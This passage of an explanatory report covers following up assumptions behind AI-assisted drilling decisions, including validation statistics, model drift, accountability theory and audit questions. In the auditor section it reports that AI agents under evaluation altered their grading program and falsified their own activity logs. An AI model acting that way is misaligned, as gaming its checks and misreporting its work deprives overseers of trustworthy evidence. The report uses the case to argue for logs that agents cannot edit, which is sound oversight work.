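Each owner should be able to stop the drilling without asking anyone. If the pressure engineer first had to persuade a manager on land, the call would use up part of the four hours. Restarting means accepting a risk that the original decision did not cover, so the supervisor should decide whether to restart and write a new record of that decision, with the failed assumption crossed out but still legible.

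The best owner for an assumption may work somewhere else. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to find out who is best placed to watch each signpost and to make sure that they can do it. For instance, the provider's staff will usually know about a software update before anyone on the rig, but they will warn the rig only if the contract or a standing arrangement requires it.

Even a well-run follow-up routine has limits, because it depends on people noticing something and acting in time. Markussen and colleagues report that the relevant safety standards recommend crediting a barrier that a person must activate with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. A company should be equally cautious about how much it relies on follow-up to reduce risk.

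### What the checks can prove

Suppose the downhole tester measures a formation pressure of 1.51 at 2,800 metres. This is good evidence that the supervisor's assumption held at that depth. But one good result is weak evidence of the tool's reliability, and the company will want to know how far to trust it on the next well.

The company might want to show that the tool's error exceeds 0.03 in fewer than 5% of cases. To do this it needs comparisons between the tool's estimates and independent measurements. If the error really did exceed 0.03 in 5% of cases, a single comparison would have a 95% chance of looking fine, and the chance that *n* independent comparisons would all look fine is 0.95ⁿ. The company can claim 95% confidence once that chance has fallen to 5% or less:

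0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

It therefore needs 59 comparisons, all within 0.03. To show that the error exceeds 0.03 in fewer than 1% of cases, it replaces 0.95 with 0.99 on the left-hand side of the formula and needs 299 comparisons, again all within 0.03. By the same formula, a short run of good results can establish little.

| Independent comparisons, all within 0.03 | Share of larger errors that the company still can't rule out, at 95% confidence |
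|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With 59 comparisons, the test fails if there is a single larger error, so a company that wants to allow for one has to plan for 93. It should set the number in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the figures look good will eventually get the result it wants.

The comparisons also have to be independent. Ten measurements taken a metre apart in the same sandstone are closer to one comparison than to ten, because whatever caused an error in the tool's estimate at the first point probably caused errors at the others. If the tool updates its estimates with each new measurement, the company must save the estimate from before the update, or it will be comparing the measurement partly with itself.

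The crew also can't choose freely where to measure, because the tester works only in rock that fluids flow through easily. Even 59 good comparisons would therefore provide little evidence about the tool's accuracy in dense shale.

### Combining results from several wells

One section of one well may supply three or four usable comparisons, so a company will have to combine results from many wells. It then assumes that the tool makes the same kinds of error in all of them.

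The tool might be accurate in nine wells out of ten but wrong all the way down the tenth because of unusual rock. If a company made ten comparisons in each of six wells and found no error above 0.03, it would have 60 good comparisons, one more than it needed. But the chance that none of the six wells is the bad kind is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so this result would be quite likely even if the tool fails in 10% of wells. For a claim about wells, the 60 comparisons count as only six, and the company would need 59 wells to support it.

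Errors in practice will rarely cluster this neatly. The company can look for clustering by listing the errors for each well before combining them. It should keep software versions separate and include wells where the tool did badly and the crew stopped using it. If crews measure only when they already distrust the estimate, the combined figures will make the tool look worse than it is.

Showing that a tool is unreliable takes far fewer comparisons than showing that it is reliable. The pressure tool gives a 90% range with each estimate, so about one measurement in ten should fall outside its range. If six out of 20 did, something would almost certainly be wrong, because a tool with accurate ranges would have six or more misses in 20 only about 1% of the time.

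The sizes of the errors can give an even earlier warning. Errors of 0.010, 0.018 and 0.026 in three successive wells would all pass the test, but they are rising, and somebody should act before the fourth well. Other indirect signs include a tool that gives wider ranges than it used to, a crew that overrides it more often, and a growing gap between its estimates and those of an older method. Markussen and colleagues recommend comparing AI results with those of another technology where possible. They add that people find small deviations hard to spot, which is especially problematic when the safety margin is also small. A margin of 0.03 is small, so somebody should plot the errors rather than rely on an impression.

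Even a large number of comparisons cannot cover conditions that have never occurred. According to Markussen and colleagues, software that has worked for years can still become dangerous when it receives a combination of inputs for the first time. The figure of 59 therefore applies only while the wells, the data and the tool stay much the same.

### When the AI system or its data change

AI systems make this condition harder to meet. Markussen and colleagues expect these systems to need more follow-up in operation than other software, partly because of model drift. Besides changes to equipment, they mention changes in staff skills and operating procedures, which people are less likely to connect with a model's accuracy. A crew that starts taking gas readings at a different point in the job may see no need for anyone to tell the owner of the pressure tool.

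A model can also affect the data that people later use to judge it. Suppose a tool predicts that a compressor will fail, and the company overhauls it in time. The compressor keeps running, and nobody can tell whether the prediction was right. If the provider then trains the model on these records, it may learn that machines with those warning signs do not fail. Markussen and colleagues call this "feedback loop bias". A company can reduce it by recording what the mechanics found when they opened the machine.

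The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on newer data, and some systems adjust themselves continuously. Markussen and colleagues recommend both. But retraining produces a different model, so earlier comparisons are no longer direct evidence about it. A company that collects ten good comparisons every three months needs about a year and a half to reach 59. If the provider updates the tool twice a year, the company will never collect 59 comparisons for any one version.

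If the company has kept the inputs and measured pressures from earlier wells, it does not have to start from nothing. It can run the new version on the old inputs and compare the results with the measurements. This works only if the provider did not use those wells to train the new version, since a model may do well on cases it was trained on. The company could withhold the data from some wells for this purpose and say so in the contract.

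Engineers often check changed software by rerunning old tests, and they normally expect the same results as before. Markussen and colleagues warn that this does not work for AI systems that can give different answers to the same input. The company can instead run each old case many times on both versions and compare how widely the answers vary. A new version with the same average but a wider spread might still use up the supervisor's 0.03.

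Providers' updates are easy to miss because the screen may look the same afterwards, so somebody should check the version number at the start of every section. In the invented case, the supervisor could leave the version off the list only while updates were blocked. If anyone lifts the block early, the assumption that the version will stay the same becomes vulnerable and should be added to the list.

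A change of use can invalidate an assumption even if the model and the data stay the same. For example, a company may test the pressure tool for choosing fluid density, and a year later a planner may use its estimates to decide how deep to set the next steel casing. The new decision may need more accuracy than the company tested for. Markussen and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI in low-risk office work may stop noticing its weaknesses and carry that habit into riskier work. The tool's owner can check the system log every few months for new kinds of questions.

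Software can do some of this monitoring, for example by warning when an input falls outside the range of the training data. Such a warning can come early because it doesn't need a pressure measurement. But the software may miss a new combination of inputs that are each within range, or a faulty sensor that reports normal values. Automatic monitoring is therefore more useful alongside the independent measurements than in place of them.

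There is little evidence of how well such monitoring works in industry. Markussen and colleagues describe methods for detecting when a model deteriorates but give no figures on how often these work in service. Havtil's staff found limited model maintenance, and Equinor missed an evaluation of Novos. Both findings suggest that companies do less follow-up than they need to.

### How follow-up fails

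The simplest failure is that nobody owns the assumption. On Deepsea Bollsta, no one had the job of connecting the odd calibration readings with the decision to leave the preventer open. An auditor can find this problem in a register by looking for owners such as "the team" or "operations" and for check dates that passed without an entry.

Naming an owner doesn't help much if that person has a strong reason not to find a problem. In their flood study, Eisinger and colleagues doubted that signposts for one assumption would work if the people responsible were not objective. A supervisor whose bonus depends on finishing the section on time should not be the only person reading the pressure tests.

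If a threshold is never reached, the assumption may be sound, the threshold may be too loose, or the crew may have stopped taking the measurement. To tell these apart, the company can apply the threshold to old wells where the tool is known to have been wrong. If a limit of 0.03 would not have caught any of those errors in time, it needs to be tighter. The company can also enter a false reading during an exercise and see whether anyone stops the job.

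Reviewers often look only at how things turned out. If the crew finishes the section at 1.56 without any fluid entering the well, they may conclude that the decision was good, even if the last pressure test showed 1.55 and the crew was lucky that nobody pulled the pipe quickly. The opposite mistake is as damaging. If the crew stops at 1.54 and mixes heavier fluid, reviewers may see a lost day and no accident, and the next crew will hesitate to stop. Dewar admits that the number of surprises good planning has prevented is hard to measure. Reviewers should therefore compare each assumption with the measurements, and check whether people did what the register required, before they consider the result.

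A run of successes can also make people forget that they are assuming anything. Dewar describes how the assumptions behind a successful plan can become part of an organisation's procedures and habits, until nobody questions them. After ten good sections, using the tool's estimate may become how the company drills. A fixed review date helps because it prompts people to check the assumptions even when nothing has gone wrong.

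Companies that take this seriously may end up with more assumptions than they can follow. It shows when one person signs 40 checks within five minutes, or when every entry reads "no change". Dewar and colleagues suggest shortening such a list by risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its chance of failing. But they are reluctant to cut early, because unlikely things happen. For example, the Army once assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe, and the disappearance of the Soviet threat would have been an obvious possibility to cross off as too unlikely.

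On a rig, the consequences of an assumption failing should count for more than the probability that it will fail. An assumption whose failure could let gas into the well should stay on the list even if everyone expects it to hold. If there are too many such assumptions for the crew to check, the company should choose a decision that depends on fewer of them.

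## Using the record to establish who is accountable

If an assumption fails in the invented drilling case and fluid from the rock enters the well, several people may have to explain themselves, including the drilling supervisor, the pressure engineer, the manager who approved the AI tool and the tool's provider. With good records, others can check these explanations against what each person knew and wrote at the time.

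*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, a regulator or a court. The actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European government, where an audit office can expose waste but usually has to rely on parliament to act. A safety auditor inside an oil company is often in the same position.

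By this definition, openness alone does not make anyone accountable, because a company can publish information that nobody in particular examines. A decision record that goes straight into an archive has the same weakness. Before a company designs its record form, it should decide who will read the records, what they may ask and what they can do about a bad answer.

### Accountability, causation and liability

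People use "responsible" for someone who caused an outcome, someone who must explain it and someone who must pay for it. These can be different parties. In the invented case, the fluid engineer who mixes the fluid to 1.56 on the supervisor's instruction helps to cause the accident but has little to explain. The supervisor has to explain the choice of 1.56 even if an error in the tool alone caused the problem. The company may be legally liable for compensation or a penalty even if every employee decided sensibly.

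A supervisor who always follows a tool scores 0 on Douer and Meyer's responsibility measure, but still has to explain why following it was sensible.

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a summary by the political scientist Olsen, in which the forum establishes facts and causes, and judges conduct and the reasons given for it against a standard. A decision record supplies many of the facts and reasons, but the standard has to come from elsewhere. The decision criteria that section 11 requires in advance are a good source, because the company wrote them before anyone knew about the accident.

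### When nobody can predict the machine

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. Society has traditionally held a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for its effects. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this would be wrong for a machine that learns, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict, even in principle, how it will behave. In his view, society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

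The argument depends on whether people must be able to predict a machine before they can be held accountable for relying on it. In the invented case, the supervisor could not predict the tool's estimate, but worked out that the decision could tolerate an error of 0.03 and arranged tests to catch any larger error. Others can judge whether that was a reasonable way to rely on an unpredictable tool, much as they would judge a ship's captain's decision to sail in uncertain weather.

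A record of assumptions therefore narrows the gap but does not close it. If everyone relied on the tool sensibly and an assumption failed anyway, nobody may deserve blame, but the supervisor still has to explain the decision and the company still has to prevent a repeat. The gap is wider where AI controls a process directly, because the only human decisions may be to install the system and set its limits. The people who made those decisions then have to answer for them, which is one more reason to keep adoption records and standing records.

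### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame often falls on somebody who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry.

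*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI and describes two accidents involving automation. In 2018 an automated Uber car failed to recognise a person with a bicycle and killed them. Prosecutors charged the safety driver in the car with negligent homicide, although people who only watch automation tend to lose track of the situation. After the crash of Air France flight 447, many people blamed the pilots. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so only the pilots seemed to have failed. Elish argues that the main causes lay in how the pilots and the automation interacted, which no certification covered.

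In both cases, somebody had assumed that a person could take over in time. If the company records that assumption, along with the time available, the evidence for it and the name of whoever accepted it, an investigator has to look beyond the person at the controls. In the Uber case, the investigator could ask who decided that a passive watcher would brake soon enough, and why.

A badly designed record can make it harder to establish who is accountable. For example, if the driller is the only person who signs anything, the driller's name will be the only one in the file after an accident. The managers who chose the AI tool, the screen and the number of people on shift also made decisions, so they need to sign records of their own.

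### Traceability and review of the whole process

An investigator can find those earlier decisions only if the records connect them. *Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) describes traceability as establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. Kroll and colleagues prefer it to transparency, which they consider weaker. Traceability links each piece of information to a goal and to a review at a particular stage, such as a handover between teams. On large construction sites, for example, checklists record changes so that specialists who never meet can learn what the others have done.

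Software tools automatically keep every version of a program, but Kroll and colleagues observe that developers record their reasons for changing its requirements only in scattered notes, if at all. A record of assumptions can supply some of those reasons. For example, a version history might show that a provider widened the depth range of a pressure tool in March, and the record could state that the provider assumed deeper rock would behave like the rock it had tested.

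A recorded reason may still be a bad one. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software that AI agents help to write, quotes a technical definition of traceability in which each element should establish its "reason for existing". It points out that the traced record contains no judgement of whether an element has delivered what its reason promised. A person has to make that judgement and needs the authority to reject the reason.

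*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) extends the review from single decisions to the whole process around them. It calls for technical logs and organisational records that suit the system, its purpose and the people who will examine it. Stated assumptions are useful here because they pass from one stage to the next. A manager buys the pressure tool assuming it works in similar rock, and a supervisor inherits that assumption a year later. A reviewer who looks only at the supervisor's decision could miss that the manager never had good evidence for the assumption.

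### Investigating the invented case

Suppose in the invented case fluid enters the well at 2,950 metres while the crew is pulling up the drill pipe, and the crew brings the well under control. The investigator first reconstructs what the supervisor knew when choosing 1.56 at 10:30. The decision record contains the earlier judgement of 1.60, the tool's range of 1.48 to 1.52, and the fact that only one nearby well had measured pressures. The investigator leaves out anything learned later. A colleague who does not know how the section ended could write this account more fairly.

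The investigator then compares each assumption with the measurements and looks up who owned it. The table gives five invented examples of possible findings.

| Finding | What went wrong | Who has to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A test at 2,900 metres showed 1.54, and drilling continued | The crew passed a threshold without stopping | The pressure engineer, and any manager who discouraged stopping |
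| The rock below 2,800 metres was too dense to test, and drilling continued | Nobody had decided what to do if a test was impossible | The supervisor |
| Someone had lifted the block on updates, and a new version was running | The company's tests no longer applied | Whoever lifted the block, and the provider if it gave no notice of the update |
| The company had tested the tool only in different rock | The company had weak evidence for the tool | The manager who approved it |
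| The formation pressure was 1.52, and all four written assumptions held | Nobody had written down how fast the crew could pull the pipe | The supervisor and whoever advised on the margin of 0.03 |

The last finding is the easiest to miss. The fluid was 0.04 above the formation pressure, more than the 0.03 margin the supervisor wanted. But that 0.03 margin made sense only if the crew pulled the pipe slowly, because pulling it quickly might lower the pressure in the well by 0.05. An investigator who checked only the four written assumptions would conclude that nothing had failed, so the investigator also has to look for assumptions the list left out.

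More than one of these findings may be true. Kroll and colleagues explain that safety researchers look for a combination of causes because an accident can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. They write that investigators at Chernobyl found no specific failed component, but that engineers had made seemingly minor changes to parts of the control rods and kept inadequate records of those changes.

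The people listed in the right-hand column have something to explain, but they may have a good explanation. For example, the pressure engineer might have noted at the time that the gauge was faulty and started a second test.

### A name on every decision

In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that a named person should own every consequential decision about AI. They wrote mainly for the laboratories that build the most powerful systems, but they want decisions recorded in the same way wherever people act on a system's output. People would complete most of the record before they act, identifying who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. Someone would add the outcome later.

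The challenger's entry would be useful in the drilling record. If the geologist in the invented case had argued for 1.58, the supervisor would have had to answer in writing before drilling began. An investigator could then tell whether the supervisor had considered the objection or never heard it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge a decision without regard to its outcome. Reviewers would ask whether the decision-maker had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered any warning, and whether anyone who gave a warning had suffered for it. If reviewers judged only outcomes, people would avoid difficult but necessary decisions, as a surgeon might keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

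Naming one person might create the crumple zone that Elish describes. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the person named should be senior and have real authority, and that the record should preserve the wider chain of evidence and responsibility. This answers the objection only if the company also names people for the earlier decisions. In the invented case, it would need to name one person for choosing 1.56, another for approving the tool and a third for staffing the shift.

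AI agents need owners too, because an agent can keep carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has moved on. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs and an expiry date. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations found unapproved agents running, but they treat the figure as rough because a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

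The proposal draws on long practice in banking, aviation and other fields, and on theories of governance. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that none of those theories proves the proposed measures will work.

### Questions for an auditor

An auditor usually arrives when nothing has gone wrong and has to judge whether the records would help if something did. The questions below are a starting point, and several are adapted from tests that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

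| Question | An encouraging answer | An answer that suggests a paper exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Who made this decision, and could they have refused? | A named person who remembers refusing once | "The committee", or someone who signs whatever arrives |
| Which decisions changed after someone objected? | Some examples, with objections dated before the decision | None in several years, or objections all dated afterwards |
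| When did anyone last use or test the power to stop the work? | A date, or a plain "never" | "The procedure gives everyone that right" |
| Which assumptions has the company replaced, and why? | The old wording, the reason and who approved the change | Only the current list exists |
| What would have changed your mind? | A measurement or an event | "Nothing", or the wording of the form |
| How would the crew notice that the tool was wrong? | Results from an exercise with a deliberate error | "They are very experienced" |
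| Who writes the AI system's log? | A separate system that the AI cannot alter | The AI agent reports on itself |
| What has the company changed because of these records? | A limit, a screen or a contract | Staff open the records only before audits |

The question about replaced assumptions comes from a bank failure that Kroll and colleagues describe. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would lower the value of the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, and the run that followed brought it down. Anyone who saw only the new assumptions would have had no reason to worry. A drilling company could do the same by relaxing a limit from 0.03 to 0.05 after a bad test, so the auditor should ask for the old versions of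 the assumptions.

Rosenbacke and colleagues report that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. An investigator cannot treat a log as independent evidence if the agent can edit it.

Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* recommends testing whether people can still detect a model's failures after long exposure to it, and whether they can scrutinise its output under time pressure. An auditor on a rig could learn more about this from watching one simulator exercise than from reading training certificates.

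Managers can rehearse good answers, so the auditor should ask people on shift the same questions and choose the records at random. The number of stops also needs careful interpretation, because a crew that has never stopped the work may be complacent or may have planned well. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider it more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge.

### Whether accountability improves decisions

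All this takes time, and the evidence is mixed on whether people who expect to explain their decisions make better ones.

Research on the question began with the errors that automation encourages. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation failed to report it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the automation despite having better information. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored simulated flights. Half had an automated aid that failed to report six of the 100 events. They missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students with no aid missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate. But students with the aid did better overall, with about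 89 correct responses compared with 84 for those without it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether accountability reduces such errors. They told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants checked the automation more and made better decisions, according to the summary by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) in *Check the box!*. The 2000 study is still the usual evidence that accountability reduces over-reliance.

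In contrast, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making trained pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and those pilots may simply have been more careful people.

Later experiments with students also produced conflicting results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), 52 students used an aid for telling friend from enemy in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

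Kupfer and colleagues found no such benefit when they asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose job applicants using a dashboard presented as a decision aid. For each of two jobs, participants picked five of ten applicants, and the dashboard misjudged three. The researchers reminded one group that they were legally responsible for the decision and told them they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. This group felt more responsible than the control group but did not check significantly more or choose better.

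A second group received a warning that systems like this make errors. For the first job, they opened about 15 detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the control group. They did not choose significantly better applicants either. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, because every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest one possible explanation for the disappointing result, based on earlier research which found that people decide better when they must answer for how they decided, but not when they must answer for the outcome. This explanation fits their own experiment poorly, since they had told participants to expect questions about their reasoning. It would still be sensible for a review to judge how people decided, because that is also fairer than judging the outcome.

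The kind of consequence also matters. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that dynamic incentives reduced over-reliance on AI and improved results, while static ones led people to focus on the reward at the expense of the task. A company that paid a fixed bonus for each override would probably get more overrides, including bad ones.

Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered experiments that may clarify this. In the first, about 400 participants forecast product demand. Some learn that they must answer for the AI's errors, while others learn that a separate team will. The second, also with about 400 people, separates the effects of bearing the blame, having one's performance monitored and being able to challenge the AI. The trial runs until December 2027.

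In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins notes that there is little research. None of these experiments tested written decision records or work in which a mistake could kill someone. For now, companies should keep records mainly because records help people investigate and correct decisions. If companies also want staff to check an AI tool more, the evidence better supports telling staff specifically how the tool can fail than reminding them that they are responsible. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) likewise found that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from AI, though it adds that research has not yet clearly established which conditions make human oversight work.

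### Defensive writing and hindsight

People who fear blame may write records to protect themselves. A supervisor could list thirty assumptions so that at least one will cover any accident, or write assumptions too vague for anyone to disprove. Kroll and colleagues warn that a large volume of irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than none, because it hides the risks that matter.

A company can discourage padding by limiting the list to load-bearing assumptions, but the fear of blame is harder to remove. According to Kroll and colleagues, organisations with good safety records investigate failures to improve the system and do not treat blaming individuals as the main remedy. This approach can be compatible with accountability, which requires consequences, because for Bovens consequences need not be punishments. Rosenbacke and colleagues include correcting the fault or changing the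 institution. In the invented case, a supervisor whose honest record revealed a missing limit on pulling speed could be questioned and given a new procedure without being dismissed.

No company can promise complete protection, because the police or a court may obtain the record. It can at least promise not to punish people for recording a doubt, but it will lose their trust the first time it breaks that promise.

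Hindsight can also make an honest record count against its writer. The supervisor in the invented case noted that only one nearby well had pressure measurements. After the accident, the note looks like a warning that the supervisor ignored, while a colleague who wrote nothing would seem to have had no warning. Investigators can correct for this by reading records of similar decisions that turned out well. If 30 of the last 40 contain the same doubt, it was a normal part of the job, and the company should ask why it kept drilling with so little data.

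### Withheld information and records that change nothing

Providers may refuse to reveal their training data or test results because they regard them as trade secrets. An investigator may then be unable to tell whether the tool was faulty or the company misused it. A contract can require the provider to show the data and results to investigators in confidence. If the provider refuses, the company should record what it asked for, what it did not receive and who decided to buy the tool anyway. The company then cannot blame its ignorance entirely on the provider. The regulator can act on such a record, but an injured worker has fewer ways to obtain an explanation because the right to one in Article 86 of the EU AI Act excludes critical infrastructure.

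The most serious doubt about records is whether they change anything. Kroll and colleagues argue that documents do very little unless people use them to work through requirements, decisions and failures. Otherwise a company can look compliant without reducing the risk. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had repeatedly warned that launching in the cold raised the risk of failure, but pressure at NASA and its contractor meant the launch went ahead anyway. Better paperwork alone would probably not have stopped it.

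Kroll and colleagues suggest that a warning is more likely to work if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. Their example is large internet companies, where engineers and managers set in advance how much failure a service may have before new launches stop. Leaders can usually still override the limit, but the company deliberately makes this burdensome and requires a written review. A drilling company could apply the same rule to its thresholds. In the invented case, a manager who wanted the crew to carry on above 1.53 would first have to sign a new decision record, and someone outside the drilling team would review it even if the section finished without trouble.
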